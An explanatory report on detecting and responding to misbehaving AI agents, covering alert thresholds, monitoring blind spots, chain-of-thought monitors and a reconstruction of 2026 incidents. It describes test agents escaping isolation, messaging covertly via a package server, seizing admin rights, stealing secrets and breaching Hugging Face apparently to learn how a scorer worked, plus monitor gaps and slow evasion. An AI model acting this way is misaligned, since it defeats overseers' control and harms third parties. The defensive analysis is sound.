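Logging suits evidence that means little alone but may become significant after a later alert. When a monitor flags a sample in training, OpenAI deliberately does no more than log that sample. NDTV Profit reports that the company keeps it and leaves the model's reward unchanged. If flagged reasoning lowered the reward, the model might learn to hide its misconduct instead of giving it up.

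Slowing an agent down gives the later stages time to finish before it has done much. If the language-model review takes 30 seconds, an agent that tries ten addresses a second will try 300 in that time, but only six if the firm limits it to one every five seconds. Legitimate jobs also take longer under the limit, but they don't fail.

Asking the administrator for approval works well when an agent has strayed from its task, but it is useless if someone has stolen the administrator's login, since the thief will approve the request. For serious actions, the request should go to a second person. The firm also has to keep approval requests rare, or people will approve them without reading them.

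Revoking a credential disrupts every session that uses it, so the damage depends on how the firm set up its credentials long before the alert. Revoking a short-lived key issued to one session affects only that session, while revoking the key to a service account shared by forty agents stops all forty. Some systems accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer, so a revoked token may keep working for a while.

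Suspending a session must also suspend its sub-agents, which may otherwise keep running after their parent stops. Suspension can also do harm. If an agent is stopped halfway through moving the payroll database, the data may be left split between the old and new locations, so the firm should let such a job reach a safe stopping point unless its next action would be the harmful one.

When paging is on, OpenAI's most urgent alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the affected workload automatically. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, so an agent would not keep running unsupervised because staff missed a page.

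OpenAI's staff don't routinely review cases from external use. The system can pause the conversation where the product supports it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. If Calder's service firm used such a model, its own staff would have to respond.

### Wrong stops and late stops

The firm can choose a response by comparing two costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is true, *W* the cost of stopping an honest agent and *L* the loss that a stop prevents when the agent is hostile. Stopping is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives

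$$p > \frac{W}{W + L}$$

Suppose a wrong suspension costs a customer $500 and a correct one prevents a loss of $100,000. The provider should then suspend a session when *p*, the probability that the alert is true, is above about 0.5%. Only 0.09% of its first-stage alerts were true, so suspending on those would cost more than it saved. After the second stage the figure was about 7.5%, which justifies suspension even though more than nine in ten of the suspended sessions would be legitimate. Slowing an agent down might cost $1 and, when the alert is true, prevent $20,000 of the loss on average. The threshold for slowing is therefore 0.005%, so the provider could slow every session that the first stage flags.

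This calculation is weak because *L* is mostly guesswork and shrinks with every minute of delay. A page that takes 15 minutes would have come too late to stop the three-minute export at Cloudflare, though an automatic pause might have stopped it. A slow response is good enough if the monitor picks up an early step, so a person alerted to the first strange login, days earlier, might also have prevented the export.

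When it would be dangerous to wait for the next stage's review and the evidence is still thin, the firm can hold the agent for a few minutes while that stage reviews the session. A short hold disrupts an honest customer much less than a suspension, and it can end automatically if the reviewer finds nothing. Holds shouldn't be too easy to trigger, because anyone who can make an honest agent look suspicious, perhaps by planting text for it to read, could use the monitor to keep Calder's payroll agents idle.

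Stopping work in response to an alert can cause long delays, even when the alert is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. A company that expects its alerts to cause such delays has a reason to set its alert thresholds too high.

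Other safeguards make a slower response less risky by limiting what an agent can do before it is stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing (running agents in a closed-off environment) and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. If Calder's agent can reach only Calder's forty servers, and its key expires after an hour, the firm can reasonably wait for a person before it suspends anything.

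## What such monitors cannot see

An aggregate monitor evaluates only recorded events, and many events go unrecorded. If the host count for one of Calder's agents is zero, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent contacted no hosts or contacted hundreds through a program that keeps no log.

This limits how much the service firm can learn from a day without alerts. Let *q* be the share of harmful sessions whose harmful actions reach the monitor's records, and *r* the monitor's recall on those sessions. Ignoring false alarms, the odds that a session is harmful after the monitor has stayed silent are

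$$\text{odds after silence} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - q\,r)$$

If every harmful session leaves a record and the monitor's recall is 90%, the absence of an alert cuts the odds that a session was harmful to a tenth of their earlier value. If only half of the harmful sessions leave a record, the odds fall only to 55% of that value. Even a perfect detector would lower them only to 50%, and the firm would need better records to lower them further.

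### One tool call, thousands of connections

Suppose an agent writes a script that tries port 22 on 4,000 internal addresses, then runs it with a single tool call. The orchestration layer records the command, the start and end times and whatever the script prints. If the script prints only "done", the record contains no addresses. The long running time is a hint, but many legitimate scripts take just as long.

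The connections do leave traces elsewhere:

| Record | Hosts in the record | Principal in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration layer | None | The agent, its session and the administrator |
| Operating-system sensor on the management machine | 4,000 | The script's process |
| Network sensor inside Calder | 4,000 | The management machine |
| Log at Calder's internet exit | None, because the traffic stays inside | None |
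| Payroll server's own log | 1 at most | The management machine |

Two of the records have the right count but identify only a process or a machine. The third identifies the agent but has no count, so the firm has to join the records.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that does the joining on one machine. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or make a connection, so the sensor can record these actions without the agent's cooperation. The tool works in four steps:

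1. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the machine's encryption library, where the text is still unencrypted.
2. It records each process that starts, each file that a process opens and each connection. It follows the family tree of processes, so a script that the agent's shell started still belongs to the agent, and it drops events from unrelated programs.
3. It links actions to the model's replies. An action counts as related if it comes from the agent's process tree, if it follows a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if it contains a filename, address or command from the reply.
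4. It gives the joined record to a second language model, which judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, a coding agent had to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent obeyed the prompt, read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. The monitoring tool captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model concluded that the actions didn't fit the task. An ordinary log of tool calls might have shown little more than a successful build command.

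The tracing slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average across three programming tasks. The exact figure isn't very reliable, because Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with the tool and three times without. The largest slowdown was from 22.5 to 23.6 seconds, which could easily come from the model taking longer on some runs. The slowdown does seem small enough for everyday use. The evaluation consists of three case studies, with no recall or false positive rate, so it is unclear how many attacks the tool would catch.

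The service firm would also lose some of the context that the tool had in these tests. The firm's orchestration software calls the model from its own servers, while the commands run on Calder's management machine. A sensor on the management machine would record the connections but not the prompts, so the firm would still need to record which process belongs to which tool call. If the agent logs in to the payroll server and runs the script there, the management machine's sensor records only that connection, so the firm would need a sensor on every machine where agents can run commands.

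Zheng and colleagues call the points where they observe the agent "tamper-proof". That holds only if the agent can't administer the machine, because an administrator can switch a sensor off. Maintenance agents often have administrator rights, so the firm should send the sensor's records to another machine immediately and treat a sensor that stops reporting as an event in itself.

### Agents outside the monitored path

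An administrator at Calder might install a coding agent on her laptop, pay for it with her own card and let it use her login. The service firm's orchestration layer would have no record of this agent. Datadog's staff found agents at their own company that similarly bypassed the approved gateway.

Outbound network logs can help Calder find agents it doesn't know about. Unless the model runs on the laptop itself, the agent has to contact a model provider, and the logs will include the provider's address. Calder can compare the machines that contact model providers with those where it knows agents run, and investigate any that appear only in the first list.

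Logged traffic to an AI provider often comes from a person using a chatbot. Because the traffic is encrypted, the log doesn't show whether an agent is at work or what anyone asked it to do. It also excludes traffic from a laptop on its owner's home connection, and providers that share addresses with other cloud services are hard to identify.

Even a company that builds frontier models can leave agents outside its monitoring. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Diario TI reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. A better detector would not have helped in those evaluations, because it would have had no input.

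OpenAI has since widened its coverage. By the end of October, according to Diario TI, it monitored every environment where models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra run with tools, along with most workloads of models it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. In its November account, OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including all internal ones that use tools. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that an outside review published in October 2026 found gaps in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

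Even a high coverage figure can mislead. Suppose the service firm monitors 99% of its agent sessions. If harmful sessions are spread evenly, *q* is 0.99, but if half of them fall in the unmonitored 1%, *q* is only 0.5. Such clustering is quite possible, since a team that skips monitoring may skip other controls too, and people tend to exempt a test environment because they believe it is isolated. The 99% is also a share of only the sessions the firm knows about, which don't include the laptop agent's.

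The firm should therefore list each exception, the reason for it, and the tools the exempt agents can use. An unmonitored agent that can only read a public manual matters much less than one that can log in to Calder's servers.

### Activity slower than every limit

An agent that contacts four new hosts an hour stays under all of the limits in the earlier example, but the limits still slow it down, which gives the firm more time to detect it. Even at 120 hosts a day, a scan of 4,000 addresses takes 34 days. If the firm deletes its events after 30 days, however, it will lose its records of the start of the scan before the scan ends.

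Slow activity is easier to catch with tests that don't depend on a rate. If an agent's task calls for eleven servers, the firm can keep a running total of the other hosts it contacts for as long as the agent exists. Ten unexplained hosts in a year may deserve a look even if no single month was unusual. This works for agents with clear assignments, but an agent that traces faults through unfamiliar systems will add to its total through legitimate work.

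The firm can also set up decoys, which are servers or credentials that no honest job uses. One contact with a decoy raises an alert at any speed. If *d* of *N* addresses are decoys and an agent picks addresses at random, the chance that it has reached at least one after *n* attempts is roughly

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 20 decoys among 4,000 addresses, the chance of hitting at least one decoy reaches one half after about 138 attempts. At four attempts an hour, that takes less than a day and a half. The chance reaches 90% after about 460 attempts, or nearly five days.

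Decoy addresses have the same weakness as the test for failed connections. An agent that works from Calder's register has no reason to try an unlisted address. If Calder lists the decoys in the register, honest agents will contact them too, and the firm will have to exempt every inventory job. A decoy credential in the secret store is probably more useful against an agent that uses the register, because an honest job has no reason to read a key that its task doesn't mention.

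### Several providers, or a model of one's own

Suppose a group tests 120 companies' servers through three model providers, 40 through each. If every provider uses a limit of 50 companies, none of them raises an alert. Linking accounts by the meaning of their requests doesn't help, because each provider can link only the accounts it serves.

If all three providers used the same hash function, they could in principle merge their HyperLogLog counters and get an estimate close to 120 without exchanging lists of addresses. But they would first have to know which accounts' counters to merge. Each provider already has this problem with its own accounts, and together they would have even more accounts to compare.

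It may be more practical to share signals by target. Each provider would report which organisations its already suspicious accounts were acting against, and the exchange would look for organisations that appear in several reports, so nobody would have to match accounts across providers. If three providers each report a suspicious account testing Calder's payroll system, someone can call Calder and ask whether it hired anyone to do so. This only helps when the accounts share a target, so it would miss the group in the example, which used each provider against different victims. To catch that group, the providers would have to share traces of the attacker, such as a network address, a payment card or a stolen key.

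Sharing also creates risks for honest customers. A security tester's client list is confidential, and a false alarm at one provider could make other providers suspicious of her too. Providers should therefore share how strong their evidence is, and each should reach its own verdict before suspending anyone. Anthropic privately shared indicators after the GTG-1002 campaign, but this was a more modest step because investigators had already decided that the activity was hostile. Pooling weak evidence during a campaign would involve many more innocent people.

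These monitors don't cover a model that the attacker runs. Some developers publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone with enough hardware run the model. A group that runs one on its own machines, with its own orchestration software, doesn't need a provider, so no provider receives its prompts or tool calls.

The group still has to contact its targets, and detection there works the same way whichever model, if any, is behind the activity. The laboratories in the port-scan studies flagged outside sources by their failed connections without knowing who ran them. Calder can do the same for incoming traffic, and it can alert on a credential's first use from a new machine.

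A target can see only the part of a campaign that reaches its own systems. If an agent makes one connection to each of 4,000 companies, each company records a single event. A cloud platform or network operator that serves many of those companies is better placed to count the connections. The target also has no access to the request that prompted the activity.

### Access that leaves no log

Target systems also have gaps. In July 2025, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft's Entra login system. He explains in *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) that it could have let him act as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any organisation using Entra. The probable exceptions were organisations on the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

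The flaw involved a type of internal credential that Microsoft's services used to act on behalf of users. Microsoft's systems didn't log when they issued one. The older interface that accepted these credentials didn't log reads, so an intruder could have copied staff details, roles, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted disks without any record of it in the victim's logs.

Changes would usually have left a log entry, but according to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise*, the entry would have attributed the change to a legitimate administrator. Mollema noticed that such entries combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service, so defenders could search for that mismatch to find past changes, though not past reads.

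The service firm's isolation rule would not have worked against this flaw, even with a longer time window or a lower limit, because no event would have recorded the principal, the credential or the tenant. Customers could not have protected themselves with stricter settings either, because the credentials bypassed the relevant access policies.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft released a worldwide fix three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal telemetry, but customers cannot verify this, because their own logs would look the same whether or not anyone had read their data.

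Most missing logs are less dramatic, and a firm can do something about them. For each system its agents can reach, the service firm can try one read, one change and one request that should be refused, then check which appear in the logs. If reads leave no record, the firm can turn on the missing log, close the old interface or route the agents through a gateway that keeps its own record. The test won't reveal a path that nobody knows about, but the firm will know not to treat an empty log as proof that nothing happened.

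### When a test and a break-in look the same

Even a complete record may not show whether an action was wrong. Suppose Calder hires a security firm to test its forty servers. The firm's agent scans ports, tries passwords and opens the payroll database to prove it can. A thief's agent could use the same tools in the same order.

If the two produce the same events *E* with the same probability, the likelihood ratio is

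$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{intrusion})}{P(E \mid \text{authorised test})} = 1$$

and the odds of an intrusion stay where they were before, however many events the monitor adds up.

The useful evidence is the agreement between Calder and the tester, which normally sets out which systems the tester may attack, from which addresses and on which dates. If Calder's staff register those terms with the service firm beforehand, the monitor can count any host outside the agreed scope. The confirmation has to come from Calder because a thief can claim to be a tester, as the GTG-1002 operators did.

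A model provider is in a harder position because it receives the tester's claim as text in a prompt and often can't reach the target's owner. It could ask testers to prove who they are and whom they work for, but a genuine tester can still exceed her contract, and only the owner can say what she had permission to do.

Agents can also cross this line in the middle of a job. The Tribune reports that the July incident began during a benchmark of the models' cybersecurity skills. In such a benchmark, agents are supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, so a high number of attempted break-ins would have looked normal. But the agents had begun attacking someone else's systems.

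### What written reasoning adds

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This text sometimes shows the purpose that a list of actions does not, as in the picture-theft task that Tian and colleagues tested.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read different parts of a model's work. The researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three kinds:

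- In intervention tests, they changed something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could work out that this had changed the model's behaviour.
- In process tests, they used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and checked whether the monitor could identify the steps that the model took.
- In outcome tests, they used tasks where they could measure a property of the result independently, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task, and checked whether the monitor could predict it.

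The monitor received only the agent's reasoning, only its actions and final answer, or all three. It did far worse with only the actions and answer than with the reasoning, and this gap appeared in almost every setting. When the monitor was allowed to think for longer, it also improved faster if it could read the agent's reasoning.

OpenAI shows this gap in charts rather than as a single number. Its score, G-mean², is usually defined as the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would score 0.81, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

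*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same ordering for two small Ouro models, which make several passes through the same layers before producing each word. The results of action-only monitoring varied widely on one set of tasks that involved judgement. The score for the larger model was between 96% and 99% whatever the number of passes, but for the smaller model it was 93% with four passes and 32% with eight.

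Despite these results, a host counter may still be a good way to find a scan. OpenAI's tests judge one model's behaviour at a time, and in many of them the only "action" is an answer to a question. When Pramod and colleagues tested agents that used tools, monitors that judged the actions recognised harmful transcripts very well. Reading an agent's written reasoning helps most when the same action could have several purposes, which is also when counts help least.

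A model's written reasoning isn't a full account of what it is doing. OpenAI found very low monitorability on one test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In another experiment, the researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". Monitors learned more from the models' reasoning before they replied than from the replies themselves, which suggests that the models weren't forthcoming in their answers. Models may also leave things out of their reasoning, and monitors that read the reasoning can't see those omissions.

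Future models may also become harder to monitor. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs did little to reduce monitorability, but OpenAI cautions that these runs are only two data points. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. This requires extra computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", and a company in a hurry may not want to accept it.

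The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has already lost more of its ability to monitor its models than it admits. The post quotes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, which calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour in wide external use, and writes that "There is no substitute for this."

Even honest reasoning reflects only what the model believes. If a thief convinces an agent that Calder has approved a security test, the agent may sincerely write that it is helping Calder find its weaknesses. The thief intends harm but the agent doesn't, so a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would find no bad intent.

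The model provider can read the agent's full reasoning, but not every provider passes it on to customers, so the service firm may receive only the tool calls and the final answer. The firm would then have to ask the provider to check the reasoning, or ask Calder's administrator what she wanted the agent to do.

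## What monitoring saw in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, exchanged messages for days and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies later published accounts with dates, which make it possible to examine what a monitor could have counted at each stage.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to monitor these agents. It supplied the models, started every agent, ran the machines they worked on and controlled the network around them, which gave it four of the five vantage points. The fifth, the target's records, was at Hugging Face. Unlike Anthropic with GTG-1002, OpenAI didn't have to guess which sessions belonged together.

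### The accounts and a timeline

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains the fullest list of dates. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible, and a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary.

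For an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated or responded, so the account of who noticed what inside the company is OpenAI's own, though OpenAI had outside advisers validate key findings.

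| Dates in 2026 | What a monitor could have counted | Who held the data | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Notes between isolated agents; contact with outside hosts | OpenAI | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | New administrator accounts; hosts reached in a port sweep | OpenAI | Staff investigated the sweep and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Requests to the package server, until it failed | OpenAI | Staff rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
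| 8–10 July | Messages, participating agents, outside hosts, shared credentials | OpenAI; outside services held parts | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Affected machines, clusters reached, credentials taken | Hugging Face; OpenAI held the messages | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents |
| 19–20 July | Unusual identity requests; secrets read | OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

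### Notes on a package server

OpenAI gave many of its agents access to Artifactory, a server from which they could download software packages without using the internet directly. Most of these agents were meant to work alone. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own.

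By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent taking part in the messages, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

Agents that have to work separately should exchange no messages, and an agent without internet permission should contact no outside hosts, so a monitor needed no baseline to flag either violation. The internet rule is easier to enforce because a network log can list destinations, whereas enforcing the message rule requires a monitor to recognise a file on a package server as a message. But some training runs had limited internet access, so the monitor would have needed each run's permissions from the orchestration layer.

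Counting the agents involved would have been harder. Many workloads used the same credential for the package server, so the server's log may have attributed a message and its reply to one principal. This is the shared-service-account problem from Calder's example. To tell the agents apart, OpenAI would have had to join the server's log with its own records of which agent ran which command.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server and created two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes. An agent that only needs to install packages has no legitimate reason to do either. A fixed rule could have raised an alert at the first new account, but responders did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July, nine days later.

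### The June alert and the July outage

On 27 June, a breadth monitor raised an alarm about a port sweep inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't have to stop.

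Heavy activity continued, and late on 4 July the package server failed. On 5 July, investigators found the unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas, changed settings and add-ons that could run commands. They correctly concluded that the server was compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route to administrator rights. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

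The investigation did not conclude that supposedly separate agents were working together in a way that could continue after the repair. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or how much the communication mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of 27 June, in which responders had already described the board. Another team had noticed the messages in May. The information evidently didn't reach the people who decided to resume testing.

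Rebuilding the server also erased the messages. A monitor that tracked only the message count would have shown a drop to zero, which could easily have looked like a successful fix.

### About 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the day after tests resumed, agents reached the outside internet again. They also set up new message boards that day. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

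That is about 14,000 messages a day, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them each made ten ordinary package requests a day, the server would already be receiving 200,000 requests, and the messages would add only 7%. An increase that small might not have exceeded a limit on total volume.

The number of agents exchanging messages would have been far more informative, because it rose from zero to over 50 in a few hours. OpenAI could have grouped them by the evaluation that launched them, as Calder's service firm groups sub-agents by their parent. The links between agents were also informative, because one agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agent runs at random, and nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to that agent.

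OpenAI also had a clue about which sessions to check most closely. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents given more reasoning effort were also more likely to take part. The figure of 47 could only be calculated afterwards, but OpenAI could have known in advance which tasks were unsolved. A monitor with a limited budget could have started with long runs on those tasks, where trouble was probably more common.

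On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The agent didn't use OpenAI's own secret store, so a count of secrets read from the store would have stayed at zero. But the credentials appeared in the agents' messages, where a scan for keys might have found them.

### What Hugging Face could observe

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on 11 July, when one of its workers (machines that prepare datasets) returned internal data to an agent. Agents first ran a command on a worker at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters, groups of machines managed as one system. They ran code on 41 workers in all.

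The number of clusters depends on what the monitor counts. Agents obtained a list of about 54 cluster destinations, but OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a highly privileged program in another. This resembles the difference between the tenants a credential could open and those an agent opened. Either number would probably be abnormal for a machine that prepares datasets.

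Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data, and it caught the intrusion by correlating several signals. This is good evidence that a target can detect agents without access to their prompts, although Hugging Face gives no recall or false positive rate for the system.

The alert also came late. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend. If its week began on Monday, at least 43 hours passed between the first leak and the detection. Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

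#### The count of 17,600 actions

The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face didn't have this total during the intrusion, so comparing it with a limit of, say, 1,000 actions would be misleading. While stopping the intrusion, the company's investigators retrieved agent logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over. They then reconstructed the actions by matching those logs with the company's own records.

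noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Day in July | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

About 28% of the actions took place on the first two days, before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. Many of those actions left nothing in Hugging Face's logs that the company could have counted. The total is also incomplete, because it includes only the actions investigators could recover.

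Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the logs. It first sent them to commercial language models, which refused to process them because they contained real attack commands. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours rather than the usual days. A firm that relies on a language model for its second stage of review should test it on real attack logs before an incident.

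The logs also gave Hugging Face an incomplete picture of the agents' purpose. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Both explanations fit an attempt to cheat, and the difference hardly affects the incident response. But this is another case where the agents' reasoning revealed more about their purpose than their actions did.

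### How the two companies made the connection

On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents had caused the incident.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package server. A role is a set of permissions that a program can use, so the alert concerned credential use. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the tool raised it.

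The delay mattered because at 14:43 agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. An alert set at ten distinct secrets an hour would have fired after they had read about 1% of these. But OpenAI already had an alert by then, so a second one would have helped only if it had automatically revoked the agents' access or led someone to revoke it quickly.

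On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Any one of these links might have had another explanation, but together they made a strong case.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had held matching evidence for days. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. With a channel for comparing credentials and server names, the companies might have connected their investigations sooner, but only once both were investigating.

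### Elastic's mapping to detection rules

Elastic, which sells security software, compared public descriptions of the intrusion with detection rules its customers can already turn on. For the entry stage, it recommends rules that detect a data-processing program unexpectedly starting a command shell or a download tool. For later stages, it recommends watching for outcomes such as access to credential stores and connections to unusual destinations.

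This advice suits the attribution problem because an agent that controls a worker runs commands under the worker's own account. A rule that treats all activity from that account as safe will miss those commands, but an unexpected read of a credential can still raise an alert.

The mapping is weaker evidence of whether the rules would have worked. Elastic did not run the rules on Hugging Face's records or estimate how many harmless jobs would trigger them, and it says it isn't claiming complete coverage. It warns that campaigns run by agents produce a surge of alerts, and it recommends using a language model to group the alerts into chains. Hugging Face already had a roughly similar system, but the agents still had the weekend to operate.

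### OpenAI's replay

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from security or system monitoring, not from a filter that read the agents' text. This doesn't show that such filters would have failed, because OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its monitors of written reasoning didn't cover these tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company later ran its monitors on records of the incident and found that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI later gave more precise figures, saying the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.

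The result is plausible because some of the agents' reasoning was open about what they were doing. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor that read only this session could have raised an alert without aggregating activity across sessions. The replay therefore supports single-session monitoring at least as much as aggregate monitoring.

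But the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, made when it already knew what had happened. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the replay used those improvements, it tested the monitor partly on the same incident that had guided them. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would also have caught this one, but staff would soon have ignored its alerts.

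It is also unclear which event the replay counts as the first escape. In OpenAI's list of events, agents were on the outside internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour later would have given about 76 hours' warning. "More than 30 hours" would be an odd description of that, so the replay probably starts from a later event.

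An early alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. In June, they investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI's most severe alerts now trigger a pause unless staff dismiss them within 30 minutes.

### A live case in September, and Anthropic's breaches

Later, in September, OpenAI's newer monitoring flagged within 15 minutes the escape that led to the 11-day training pause. This live detection is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance that the run would contain an escape. Still, it is one case, and it came to light because the monitor caught it. A similar escape that the monitor missed might have gone unrecorded.

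Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests dated back to April, so the earliest took place roughly three months or more before the announcement. Anthropic may have noticed some of the activity well before announcing it, so this gap is only an upper limit on the delay in detection.

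One of Anthropic's models also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Publishing a package may take only one tool call, and the installations happen on other people's machines. A monitor at Anthropic could have recorded the upload, but it would have needed data from the package's host or the affected organisations to count all 15 systems.

### Unwatched signals or hindsight

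Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes the view that OpenAI had enough warning but missed several signs and failed to act on them. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. Reuters' sources also said staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data from these tests.

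The other reading is that the signals look clear only because everyone now knows the outcome. A port sweep is weak evidence of trouble in a hacking test, and servers also fail for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's own wording falls between the two readings. In its technical report, it says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a shorter account published the same day, it says they "should have".

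How reasonable it was to continue in June depends on what the staff already knew. Suppose they believed that one hacking test in 1,000 escapes its limits, and that a port sweep is twice as likely in a test that escapes as in one that doesn't. Seeing a sweep would then raise the chance of an escape to only 0.2%. If wrongly stopping a test costs $50,000 and rightly stopping one prevents a $10 million loss, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of an escape is above about 0.5%, so letting the test run would be reasonable.

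Someone who knew that agents had reached the internet in May might instead start from a chance of one in 20, which the same sweep would raise to nearly 10%, far above the threshold. These invented numbers show how an ambiguous alert can justify a stop when the people who receive it know about the earlier ones.

Staff can fairly argue that the port sweep by itself looks more serious in hindsight than it did at the time. That argument is a weaker defence of the decision to continue, because the same investigation had found the message board and the route to other systems. It doesn't apply at all to the period from 8 to 19 July, when agents without internet permission were contacting outside hosts, because recognising that breach of the rules didn't require hindsight.
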